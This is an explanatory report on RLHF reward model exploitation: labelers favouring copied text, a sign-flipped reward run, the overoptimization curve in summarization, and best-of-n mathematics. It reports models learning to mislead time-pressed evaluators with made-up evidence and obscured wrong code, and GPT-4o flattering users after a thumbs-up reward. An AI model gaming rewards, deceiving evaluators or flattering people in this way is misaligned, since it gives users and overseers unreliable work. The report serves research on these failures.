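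This explanation doesn't account for the comparisons with human-written reference summaries. The researchers thought the reference summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better than the policy's, but the labelers preferred the policy's by a wide margin. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the reference summaries 97 percent of the time on TL;DR and 89 percent on CNN/Daily Mail.

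The second explanation is that labelers used copying as a quick check. Finding a copied sentence in the source is easier than understanding the source well enough to verify a paraphrase. In its 2019 post, OpenAI describes the labelers' rule as "if the summary copies, then select it" and says they wanted to work as fast as possible. The paper says only that labelers who check mainly for copying can work quickly. The instructions for news articles may have encouraged the habit, since they told labelers to reject quotations that didn't appear word for word in the article.

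A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found evidence that the earlier labelers' taste in news summaries was more sensible than it had seemed. Their own, better-trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, rating the sentences 6.23 and the summary 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Length explained part of the difference, but after adjusting for it, the three sentences still rated slightly higher, at 5.68.

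The researchers then examined 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the three sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The reference summaries are highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset omits the headlines. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

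The preference for copied text on CNN/Daily Mail is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. TL;DR provides better evidence, because simple copying did poorly there with the 2020 labelers, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred the opening sentences almost every time. This comparison is also imperfect, because the 2019 labelers may have seen worse reference summaries than the 2020 labelers. Stiennon and colleagues removed reference summaries shorter than 24 tokens and noted that those under 16 were usually poor.

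Both explanations are probably partly right. A direct test would be to have labelers choose between an accurate paraphrase of a post's main point and a sentence copied from the post about something unimportant. Labelers who care about accuracy and content should pick the paraphrase, while those who look for copied text should pick the copied sentence.

### How far the labelers agreed

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same output out of four. To do this, two of the researchers labeled each of 100 comparisons that several labelers had already answered.

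| Who was compared | Positive sentiment | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The text of the paper gives the agreement between researchers and labelers as 38 percent for sentiment and 46 percent for TL;DR. In the paper's table, those are the rates between pairs of labelers, so the figures in the text seem to come from the wrong row.

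Agreement rates offer some evidence on whether labelers used shortcuts. On sentiment, labelers agreed with researchers at least as often as with each other, as one would expect if they were attempting the same task less carefully. On TL;DR, they agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own. The margins of error are too wide to be sure. All 100 comparisons used summaries from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied, so the figures don't directly show how labelers treated copied text.

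To check quality, Scale AI had a few trusted labelers answer a large set of comparisons. It mixed the ones they agreed on into everyone's work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This catches careless labelers but would miss a shortcut that the trusted labelers also used. The check also became weaker during training, because the test items contained summaries from the original GPT-2, which came to look different from those of the current policy.

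Online collection made this harder, because new labels had to come back within about half an hour. The researchers blame online collection for their failure to notice and penalize the copying.

Labelers did prefer the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's, but the paper gives two figures for how often they did so on TL;DR. The introduction gives 71 percent, and the results table gives 64 percent, with 65 percent for CNN/Daily Mail. The 64 percent figure is safer to use because the paper describes how the researchers obtained it. Both TL;DR figures come from comparing single training runs, which varied a lot. On TL;DR, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time.

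Labels collected during training could end exploitation in Atari because those labels were correct. In the summarization runs, such labels improved the policy by the labelers' standard, and would have done so whether that standard was accuracy or copying.

### A run with the sign reversed

One accident in the 2019 project can look like an extreme case of exploitation. While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to produce positive text. Normally this would have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The policy in effect trained on

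−r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

so it sought the lowest scores from the reward model while staying close to natural language. The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out when training had finished. They suggested that labelers should be able to halt a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop production by pulling a cord.

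This failure came from a sign error in the implementation. In exploitation, the reward model scores bad behaviour too highly, and the training algorithm correctly pursues the high score. Here the reward model gave the bad text very low scores, as the labelers did, but the algorithm pursued the wrong quantity. Correcting the sign was enough to fix the run. Better labels, which reduce exploitation, would have led the policy to worse text by making the reward model more accurate.

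### Training the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, wanted to prevent another mismatch between labelers and researchers. They switched from online labeling to large batches, which gave them time to check the labels before training a policy on them.

The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers. Before writing the instructions, they compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small group of labelers. New labelers went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. They received an hourly wage, so rushing through comparisons did not earn them more.

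The comparison procedure also made it harder for labelers to take shortcuts. Before seeing the post, the labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might overlook. The labeler compared the summaries only after this step, using a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10 and 20 percent of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers find disagreements and discuss them in a chat room, in office hours or on video calls. The researchers dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

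On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (± 2), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (± 4). These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because labelers now chose between two summaries and would have agreed half the time by chance. A rough correction is to express each figure as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Among researchers judging TL;DR summaries, that share was 48 percent in 2019 and 46 percent in 2020. Between labelers and researchers, it rose from 17 to 54 percent. The task was apparently about as ambiguous as before, but the labelers' standard had moved much closer to the researchers'.

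The 77 percent figure covers only summaries from one supervised model, for which the researchers had the most data. They estimate agreement at 73 percent over all the comparisons used to train the reward model. The best labelers reached about 85 percent on the easiest comparisons, and the weakest about 65 percent on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same feedback-trained policy. As a policy improves, its summaries tend to become harder to tell apart, so people may judge least reliably when training depends most on their judgments.

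Copying was no longer a major problem. Stiennon and colleagues measured the overlap in word pairs between summary and post, and found 46 percent for their larger feedback-trained model and 49 percent for the supervised model it started from. The labelers may not be the reason, since the team had also switched to larger models and started the policy from a supervised one. In 2019, a supervised start alone had cut copying on TL;DR from 71 to 6 percent, even with the old labelers. The improvement in agreement is better evidence that the training worked.

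Labelers' agreement with researchers is a limited standard, because both groups can miss the same problems and so agree closely while being wrong. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as producing summaries that are good by their own judgment, which is reasonable for short Reddit posts that anyone can read.

Ziegler and colleagues had proposed giving labelers an easier task than comparing two summaries, which was to describe a problem with one summary or suggest a correction. Two labelers who weigh the faults of two summaries may honestly disagree about which is better. When they describe problems with one summary, they may name different ones, but each is more likely to accept that the problem the other named is real.

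### Wrong answers that evaluators approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on rewards learned from people, makes a model's answers better or only more convincing. They studied tasks that take much longer to check than a Reddit summary, which takes a minute or two.

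The researchers needed tasks with known right answers. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average). The researchers ran the question-answering experiment with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models.

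The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried evaluator. Because people in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, the students had ten minutes, and evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

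| Experiment | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained models' output. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests.

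Training made wrong outputs harder for evaluators to catch. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator cited its made-up statistics as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written before training passed 58 percent of the full test set but failed the evaluator's first test. The program written after training passed only 27 percent of the full set but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

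When Wen and colleagues used the same training program but rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed rewards rather than the training program.

Researchers have since disagreed about how flawed those rewards were. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made exploitation much more likely than in a realistic setup. In the question-answering experiments, the policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training, and the reward model saw none of the passage. They estimated that more than 85 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

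Under these conditions the policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize one, so almost the only way to raise the score was to argue more persuasively. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving it and the policy the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose during training, to more than 70 percent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

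The original team replied that the reward model was meant to imitate a person without time to check a long text, and that shortening inputs is common practice. The first point has some merit, because the labelers of 2019 may have judged summaries in a similar way. But it doesn't explain why the policy should lack access to the evidence, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that.

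Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. People under time pressure accepted more wrong outputs after training, and no later result contradicts that measurement. The title's broader claim, that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect, now has much less support. The evidence from the programming experiment is the least weakened of the three, although the code also truncated about a third of its problem descriptions. That experiment used no learned reward model, so it shows what can happen when a policy trains on a crude imitation of an evaluator, but it is weaker evidence about rewards learned from comparisons.

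### Approval from ChatGPT's users

In a case from 2025, the judges were not paid to be careful. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

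The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said this signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Willison (2025) quotes the company's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy.

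A thumbs-up requires less judgment than a labeler's comparison. The user sees one reply, has no instructions for judging it, and may approve it just because it was pleasant. Flattery can therefore get a thumbs-up without making the answer more useful, much as copying could satisfy a labeler without making a summary more informative.

OpenAI had some warning before the release, because some testers felt the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, with no mention of sycophancy. The company went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different groups different versions of a product.

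The A/B tests were a poor check on this problem because they measured the reactions of the same kind of judge whose approval the model had trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned in 2019 about evaluating a policy with the labelers who had trained it. The testers were closer to independent judges, but there were few of them and their doubts were vague.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the company changed several things at once and did not report how much the thumbs-up signal contributed on its own. In the summarization work, a labeler who picks a copied sentence without reading the post is doing the assigned task badly, but a ChatGPT user who enjoys a flattering reply and rates it highly has reported a real preference. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes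 over time. More careful ratings of single replies would not measure those changes, since a user may see the harm in constant agreement only after many conversations.

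## Summary quality as optimization against the reward model increases

The labelers of 2019 liked the copied sentences that the policy produced, and many ChatGPT users liked the flattery they received. In 2020, however, Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers disliked some summaries that scored very highly with a reward model trained on the labelers' own choices. The researchers had trained several policies against this reward model, each with a different amount of optimization, and found that summary quality rose at first and then fell as optimization increased.

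### The task and the models

The policy had to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can't read it. After filtering, their version of the TL;DR dataset contained 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships.

The researchers used models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each model to imitate the reference summaries, then used the resulting supervised model as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. They gave the reward model an added final layer that outputs a single score. During reinforcement learning, the policy generated a million summaries while the reward model stayed frozen.

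The team trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then. The optimization experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the third generation, called rm3. In four fifths of its roughly 47,000 training comparisons, both summaries came from people or from supervised models. The rest included at least one summary from an optimized policy, but none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from the supervised model it started from. The data therefore contained little that resembled the output of a strongly optimized policy.

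### How the labelers' preference changed

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against rm3 with different values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. A lower β lets the policy move further from the supervised model to get a higher score. The researchers measured each policy's quality by how often labelers preferred its summaries to the reference summaries for the same posts.

The researchers also used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict this share from the reward model's scores, so they could compare the predicted and actual shares for every policy.

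Under light optimization, labelers preferred the policy's summaries more often than they had preferred the supervised model's. With further optimization, the actual preference rate was lower than predicted and then declined, even though lower values of β kept raising the average score. Eventually the reward model was "anti-correlated with human preferences", so policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less.

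The paper gives both β and the KL divergence for three policies trained against rm3. It gives only the divergence for a fourth, which produced the paper's examples of overoptimized text. The last column of the table converts each divergence into an average change per token, assuming summaries of 48 tokens.

| β | Distance from the supervised model (nats) | How many times likelier each token became, on average |
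|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| Not given | 250 | About 180 |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 made the policy's distance from the supervised model five times as large. The policy at 250 nats was so much farther away that it typically chose words the supervised model would hardly ever have chosen.

The paper's text does not state the distance at which quality peaked, but OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, locates the peak by score. The best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries, so optimization apparently helped up to about that score. Beyond it, rm3's scores were based on few human-written examples and no longer indicated quality.

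A difference in standards is unlikely to explain the fall, because the judges came from the same group of labelers whose choices had trained the reward model. Their standards could have drifted over the months, but the researchers checked for this by repeating one kind of comparison, supervised summaries against reference summaries, in most batches, and the result stayed roughly constant. The most likely explanation is that rm3 predicted these labelers' preferences badly for kinds of text it had not been trained on.

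### What the overoptimized summaries looked like

The paper prints eight summaries from the policy at 250 nats alongside the posts' reference summaries. One post is by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders if it is too late. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then mentions damage to his long-term fitness progress and ends with a profane demand for a change of policy. OpenAI also prints a more ordinary summary of this post, which starts "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time."

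The other seven summaries follow nearly the same template. Somebody behaves stubbornly, often despite an attempt at compromise, and this is "negatively effecting" something. All eight contain a run of three question marks, the misspelling "thoght", the word "dumbass" and a "pls" near the end. They use the same terms for a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge, a roommate who keeps the rent and a girlfriend who still talks to her ex. Stiennon and colleagues call the summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still reflect the rough gist of each post.

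The template may exaggerate features that made summaries good in the training data. Many posts describe a conflict, the harm it is doing, and what the poster has tried, then ask for advice. Labelers valued summaries that covered such points, and the template has a place for each. A reward model could learn that good summaries include these points without learning that people dislike broken English and insults. The supervised models rarely wrote that way, so labelers had few chances to reject such writing in the comparisons. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

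In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist was initially puzzled that training on a frozen reward model had worked, because the 2017 Atari experiments had found that a reward model trained only on early comparisons could lead to bizarre behaviour. A commenter suggested that the KL penalty, which the Atari agents lacked, was enough to explain the difference. nostalgebraist found this plausible and added that the overoptimized summaries were also bizarre behaviour. The comparison of policies supports the commenter's suggestion, because the same frozen reward model produced better summaries under a strong penalty and this odd template when the policy could move much further.

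### Why quality can rise before it falls

The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty shows how one reward model can have both effects. As before, ρ is the starting model, π is the policy, and r(x, y) is the score of summary y for post x. Suppose that π already has the highest possible average penalized reward. Moving a little probability from one summary to another then can't raise the average, which is only possible if every summary has the same penalized reward:

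r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] = c

If some summary had a higher penalized reward than the others, making it more likely would be an improvement. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( (r(x, y) − c) / β )

The constant c only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Otherwise, the formula is the one Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019, which multiplies each summary's starting probability by exp(r/β). When β is large, this factor is close to 1 for every summary and the policy hardly changes. As β falls, the factor grows very large for high-scoring summaries, and a summary's starting probability matters less.

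An invented example with only three possible summaries shows the effect. A dull summary has a score and a true value of 0, and a good one has a score and a true value of 1. A bizarre one has a true value of −2, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 4. The starting model writes the dull summary with probability 0.5, the good one with probability 0.499, and the bizarre one with probability 0.001. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of β.

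| β | Dull | Good | Bizarre | Mean model score | Mean true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.2% | 71.0% | 2.9% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 51.4% | 41.6% | 2.18 | −0.32 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.99 | −1.99 | 6.87 |

At β = 1, the policy mostly replaces dull summaries with good ones, because both are common and the reward model ranks them correctly. The bizarre summary becomes almost 30 times as likely but is still rare, so average quality improves. At β = 0.5, the bizarre summary makes up two fifths of the output, and at β = 0.25 it makes up nearly all of it, though the mean score rises at every step.

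The change is abrupt because the odds of the bizarre summary against the good one depend exponentially on 1/β. The bizarre summary starts out 499 times less likely than the good one but scores 3 points higher, so the optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(3/β). At β = 1 that factor is 20, and the good summary is still much more likely. At β = 0.5 the factor is 403, which makes the two almost equally likely, and at β = 0.25 it is about 163,000.

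A general rule locates the peak. If t is the true value of a summary, and the averages run over the summaries that the current optimal policy writes, then

d(mean t) / d(1/β) = covariance of r and t

Relaxing the penalty slightly therefore raises quality while the policy's higher-scoring summaries tend to be better, and lowers it once they tend to be worse. Applying the rule to the score gives the variance of r, which can't be negative, so the mean score never falls as β decreases. In the example, the covariance is 0.24 for the starting model and −0.06 at β = 1, and the true value peaks at a β of about 1.1.

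The covariance depends on what the current policy writes, so we can't predict where the peak will be from the reward model's accuracy on the starting model's output. If labelers compared pairs of different summaries from the starting model in the example, the reward model would agree with them 99.6 percent of the time. It would still agree 87 percent of the time on pairs from the policy at β = 1, even though optimizing beyond that point makes the policy worse. The reward model's largest errors are in the few pairs it gets wrong, and training moves the policy toward those errors.

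Real training may not reach the limit that the formula describes. Ziegler and colleagues compared trained policies with estimates of the optimal one on their positive-text task, using a small model and taking the reward from an automatic classifier. After two million continuations, the policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy exploits a reward model can therefore depend on how long it is trained as well as on β.

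PPO also can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has sampled it. A summary with a probability of 0.001 would appear about a thousand times in a million samples. The starting model would probably never have produced, by chance, the whole template that the policy wrote at 250 nats. But the policy could have reached it in stages, if each misspelling or stock phrase raised the score a little and so became common enough for the next one to appear beside it.

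### Labels on the optimized policies

Ziegler and colleagues had proposed in 2019 to collect comparisons in batches by training a policy against a frozen reward model, having labelers judge its output, and retraining the reward model on the enlarged dataset. Stiennon's team did this with the three policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Labelers judged these policies' summaries, and the comparisons became part of the training data for rm4, the final generation of reward models.

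According to the paper's breakdown of the dataset, rm4 had about 17,600 more comparisons than rm3. Of these, 12,081 included at least one summary from the three policies: 2,500 for the policy at 3.8 nats, 4,904 for the one at 9.4, and 4,677 for the one at 19.0. In 8,665 comparisons, both summaries came from the same policy. These are especially useful because they show whether the score still ranks better summaries above worse ones within one policy's output, which determines whether more optimization would help.

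The final policies trained against rm4 with β at 0.05. The smaller policy ended 18.0 nats from its supervised model, and the larger one ended 14.0 nats from its own. Both distances are below the 19.0 nats of the most strongly optimized policy whose summaries labelers had compared. The final reward models therefore had training data from policies that had moved about as far, although policies that move the same distance can produce different kinds of summaries. The breakdown lists no comparisons for the policy at 250 nats.

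The paper's results can't establish whether the new labels removed the errors that the rm3 policies had exploited. The fourth generation also benefited from cleaner data and better training settings, and Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from. They also did not publish a second curve for PPO policies trained against rm4, which would have shown whether the peak had moved.

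*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later studied the same kind of repetition more systematically, in a simulation that used a gold reward model in place of the human judge. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the trained reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimization. Stiennon's team also started its final policies from supervised models rather than from policies trained against rm3.

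### What the final models achieved

Labelers preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. OpenAI reported 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, or about 65 percent after adjusting for the length of its summaries.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important information, and overall quality. The larger policy scored higher than the supervised models on all four, most of all on coverage. It got a perfect overall score for 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 23 percent for the reference summaries and 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size.

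The gains also appeared on news articles, although the policies were trained only on Reddit posts. On CNN/Daily Mail, the larger policy's summaries received an average overall rating of 5.25, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on Reddit. A model of the same size trained on the news summaries received 5.4, and its summaries were about 70 percent longer.

nostalgebraist objected that the people who rated the final summaries seemed to be the same ones who had supplied the training comparisons. A policy trained to please certain people will naturally please them more than a model trained to imitate Reddit users. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with supervised models. A more even test would have paid labelers to write good summaries and trained a supervised model on those, which the researchers considered too expensive. The gain from 43 to 61 percent therefore combines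 the effect of reinforcement learning with that of a better target.

The objection is less damaging to the claim that the summaries were good. In this evaluation, labelers agreed with the researchers 73 percent of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, so their preferences weren't unique to the labelers. They had also completed the training that the team introduced after the 2019 copying problem.

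These gains and the template of misspellings came from nearly the same method, with PPO and a frozen reward model in both cases. The rm3 policies also improved under light optimization, which makes the result more worrying in practice than the failure of a reward model that never worked. A developer who sees the first policies improve has good reason to continue, and the reward model's score keeps rising after the summaries have started to get worse.

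The final policies may not have stopped before their own peak. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers on 62 percent of pairs of summaries from the larger final policy, while labelers agreed with each other on about 60 percent, which suggests its scores were still a useful guide at 14 nats. But as the three-summary example shows, a reward model can rank most pairs correctly even after the peak, so the agreement rate is only indirect evidence that the policy stopped before it.

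### Repeating the experiment

The curve comes from a single reward model of the smaller size, on one task with short texts mostly about one kind of subject. It shows that labelers' preference can fall while the reward model's score rises, but with other reward models, preference could peak at a very different distance.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the project with openly available Pythia models and found the same kind of failure. They trained three model sizes on the same Reddit data, with four random seeds each and β at 0.05, and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. The best policy with 6.9 billion parameters won nearly 80 percent of its comparisons. However, two of the runs with one billion parameters ended about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised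 model, and their summaries won less than 20 percent of the time.

These two policies had learned to run their words together into long strings without spaces. The template of Stiennon's overoptimized policy is quite different, as one would expect if each reward model has its own errors. The two runs had also earned a higher penalized reward than the others of that size, so a developer who chose the run with the highest reward would have picked a bad one. Stiennon's team had reached only 14 to 19 nats with the same β, so a β that keeps a policy within a safe distance in one project may not do so in another.

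GPT-3.5 was a questionable judge of the smallest models, though. Huang and colleagues found that their one-billion-parameter reward models agreed with it on only about 40 percent of the comparisons in the dataset, which is worse than chance. Some of the low preference could therefore reflect a disagreement that existed before optimization. The strings of joined words are stronger evidence, because readers can tell that they are bad summaries without relying on GPT-3.5.

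Stiennon and colleagues did not fit a formula to their curve, so their results can't be used to predict how far one could safely optimize against a larger reward model or one trained on more data. Fitting a formula would have required many more policies and far more precise measurements. Distinguishing a policy that wins 61 percent of comparisons from one that wins 58 percent, with the usual margin of two standard errors, takes more than 2,000 judgments of each. Collecting the training data alone had already taken thousands of hours of work by about 80 contractors, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

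Because of this cost, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) replaced the labelers with a gold reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also used a gold reward model as the judge on the Reddit task, and again plotted the share of wins over the reference summaries against distance from the starting model. The methods it studies train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy's share of wins also fell when these methods let it move too far from the starting model.

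## Best-of-n sampling as a second way to apply optimization

Each point on the curve of summary quality required training a separate policy with PPO. Stiennon and colleagues also tried a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the supervised model writes n summaries of the same post and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n applies more optimization, much as a lower β does with PPO.

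Best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute to use in a product, because the model must generate n answers for each one it returns. It has advantages for measurement because it leaves the supervised model's weights unchanged. Researchers don't have to choose a learning rate, and they avoid the risk that two training runs with the same settings produce different models.

Best-of-n also depends only on how the reward model ranks the summaries. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the same summary on top, whereas with PPO it would have the same effect as dividing β by ten. Researchers can therefore use best-of-n to compare scoring rules with different scales, such as ROUGE and a reward model. A short formula also gives, at least approximately, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting model.

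### The distance from the starting model

A summary's rank u is the share, from 0 to 1, of the supervised model's summaries that score lower. A summary at rank 0.9 scores higher than 90 percent of them. If no two summaries tie, the ranks of randomly drawn summaries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 everywhere.

The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability u^n. The density of the highest rank is the derivative of this:

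n u^(n−1)

The density was 1 before selection, so n u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a summary at rank u. With n = 8, a summary at the top becomes eight times as likely and one in the middle becomes a sixteenth as likely. Summaries below a rank of about 0.74 become less likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected summaries:

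KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log[ n u^(n−1) ] du = log n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log u du

The last integral is the average logarithm of the winning rank. Integrating by parts gives −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 1.00 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.6 |

Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats of distance from the starting model, so best-of-n can't get very far. It would need about 120, 33,000 and 485 million summaries per post to match the distances of the three PPO policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. To match the policy at 250 nats, which produced the template of misspellings and insults, it would need a 110-digit number of summaries per post.

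The ranks also determine how often the reward model scores the best of n summaries above one more summary from the supervised model. Each of the n + 1 summaries is equally likely to have the highest score, so the best of the first n wins with probability n/(n+1), which is 89 percent for n = 8 and 98 percent for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is the highest possible win rate, since ties can only lower it. A reward model that assigned scores at random would produce the same percentages, so they are not evidence of quality.

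### What happens when outputs repeat

The derivation assumes that there are no ties. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao state this condition as the absence of point masses, meaning that no single output has a probability above zero. Language models don't strictly meet it, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are that output, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the better output, and its KL divergence from the starting model approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.2 nats at n = 8 and grows without limit as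 n increases.

The error is small when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.01 nats for n = 2,048 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Beirami and colleagues found the formula noticeably too high when n was only about 20 for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where a model has few likely answers. Summaries of Reddit posts can vary much more, so the formula is probably close for them.

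Any remaining error makes best-of-n look further from the starting model than it is. Published curves that use the formula therefore, if anything, understate how much reward best-of-n gains for a given distance.

### Optimizing ROUGE and optimizing reward models

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to compare ROUGE with their reward models as optimization targets. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. For ROUGE and each of three reward models, they selected the summary with the highest score. Two were the final reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the third was an earlier version of the smaller one, trained on about 75 percent as much data. Labelers then judged the selected summaries.

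Quality under ROUGE peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower level than under any of the reward models, and the data suggested that it fell much faster after the peak. Overoptimization can therefore affect a fixed formula that counts words as well as neural networks trained on human comparisons.

This comparison isolates the effect of the scoring rule better than a comparison between PPO runs would have. All four rules ranked samples from the same model, and for a given n, selection shifted the output distribution about equally far from that model's. The differences in quality must therefore come from which summaries each rule ranked highest.

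ROUGE was also the weakest predictor of labelers' preferences before any optimization. On pairs of summaries from the same supervised model, it agreed with labelers 58 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the smaller reward model and 71 percent for the larger.

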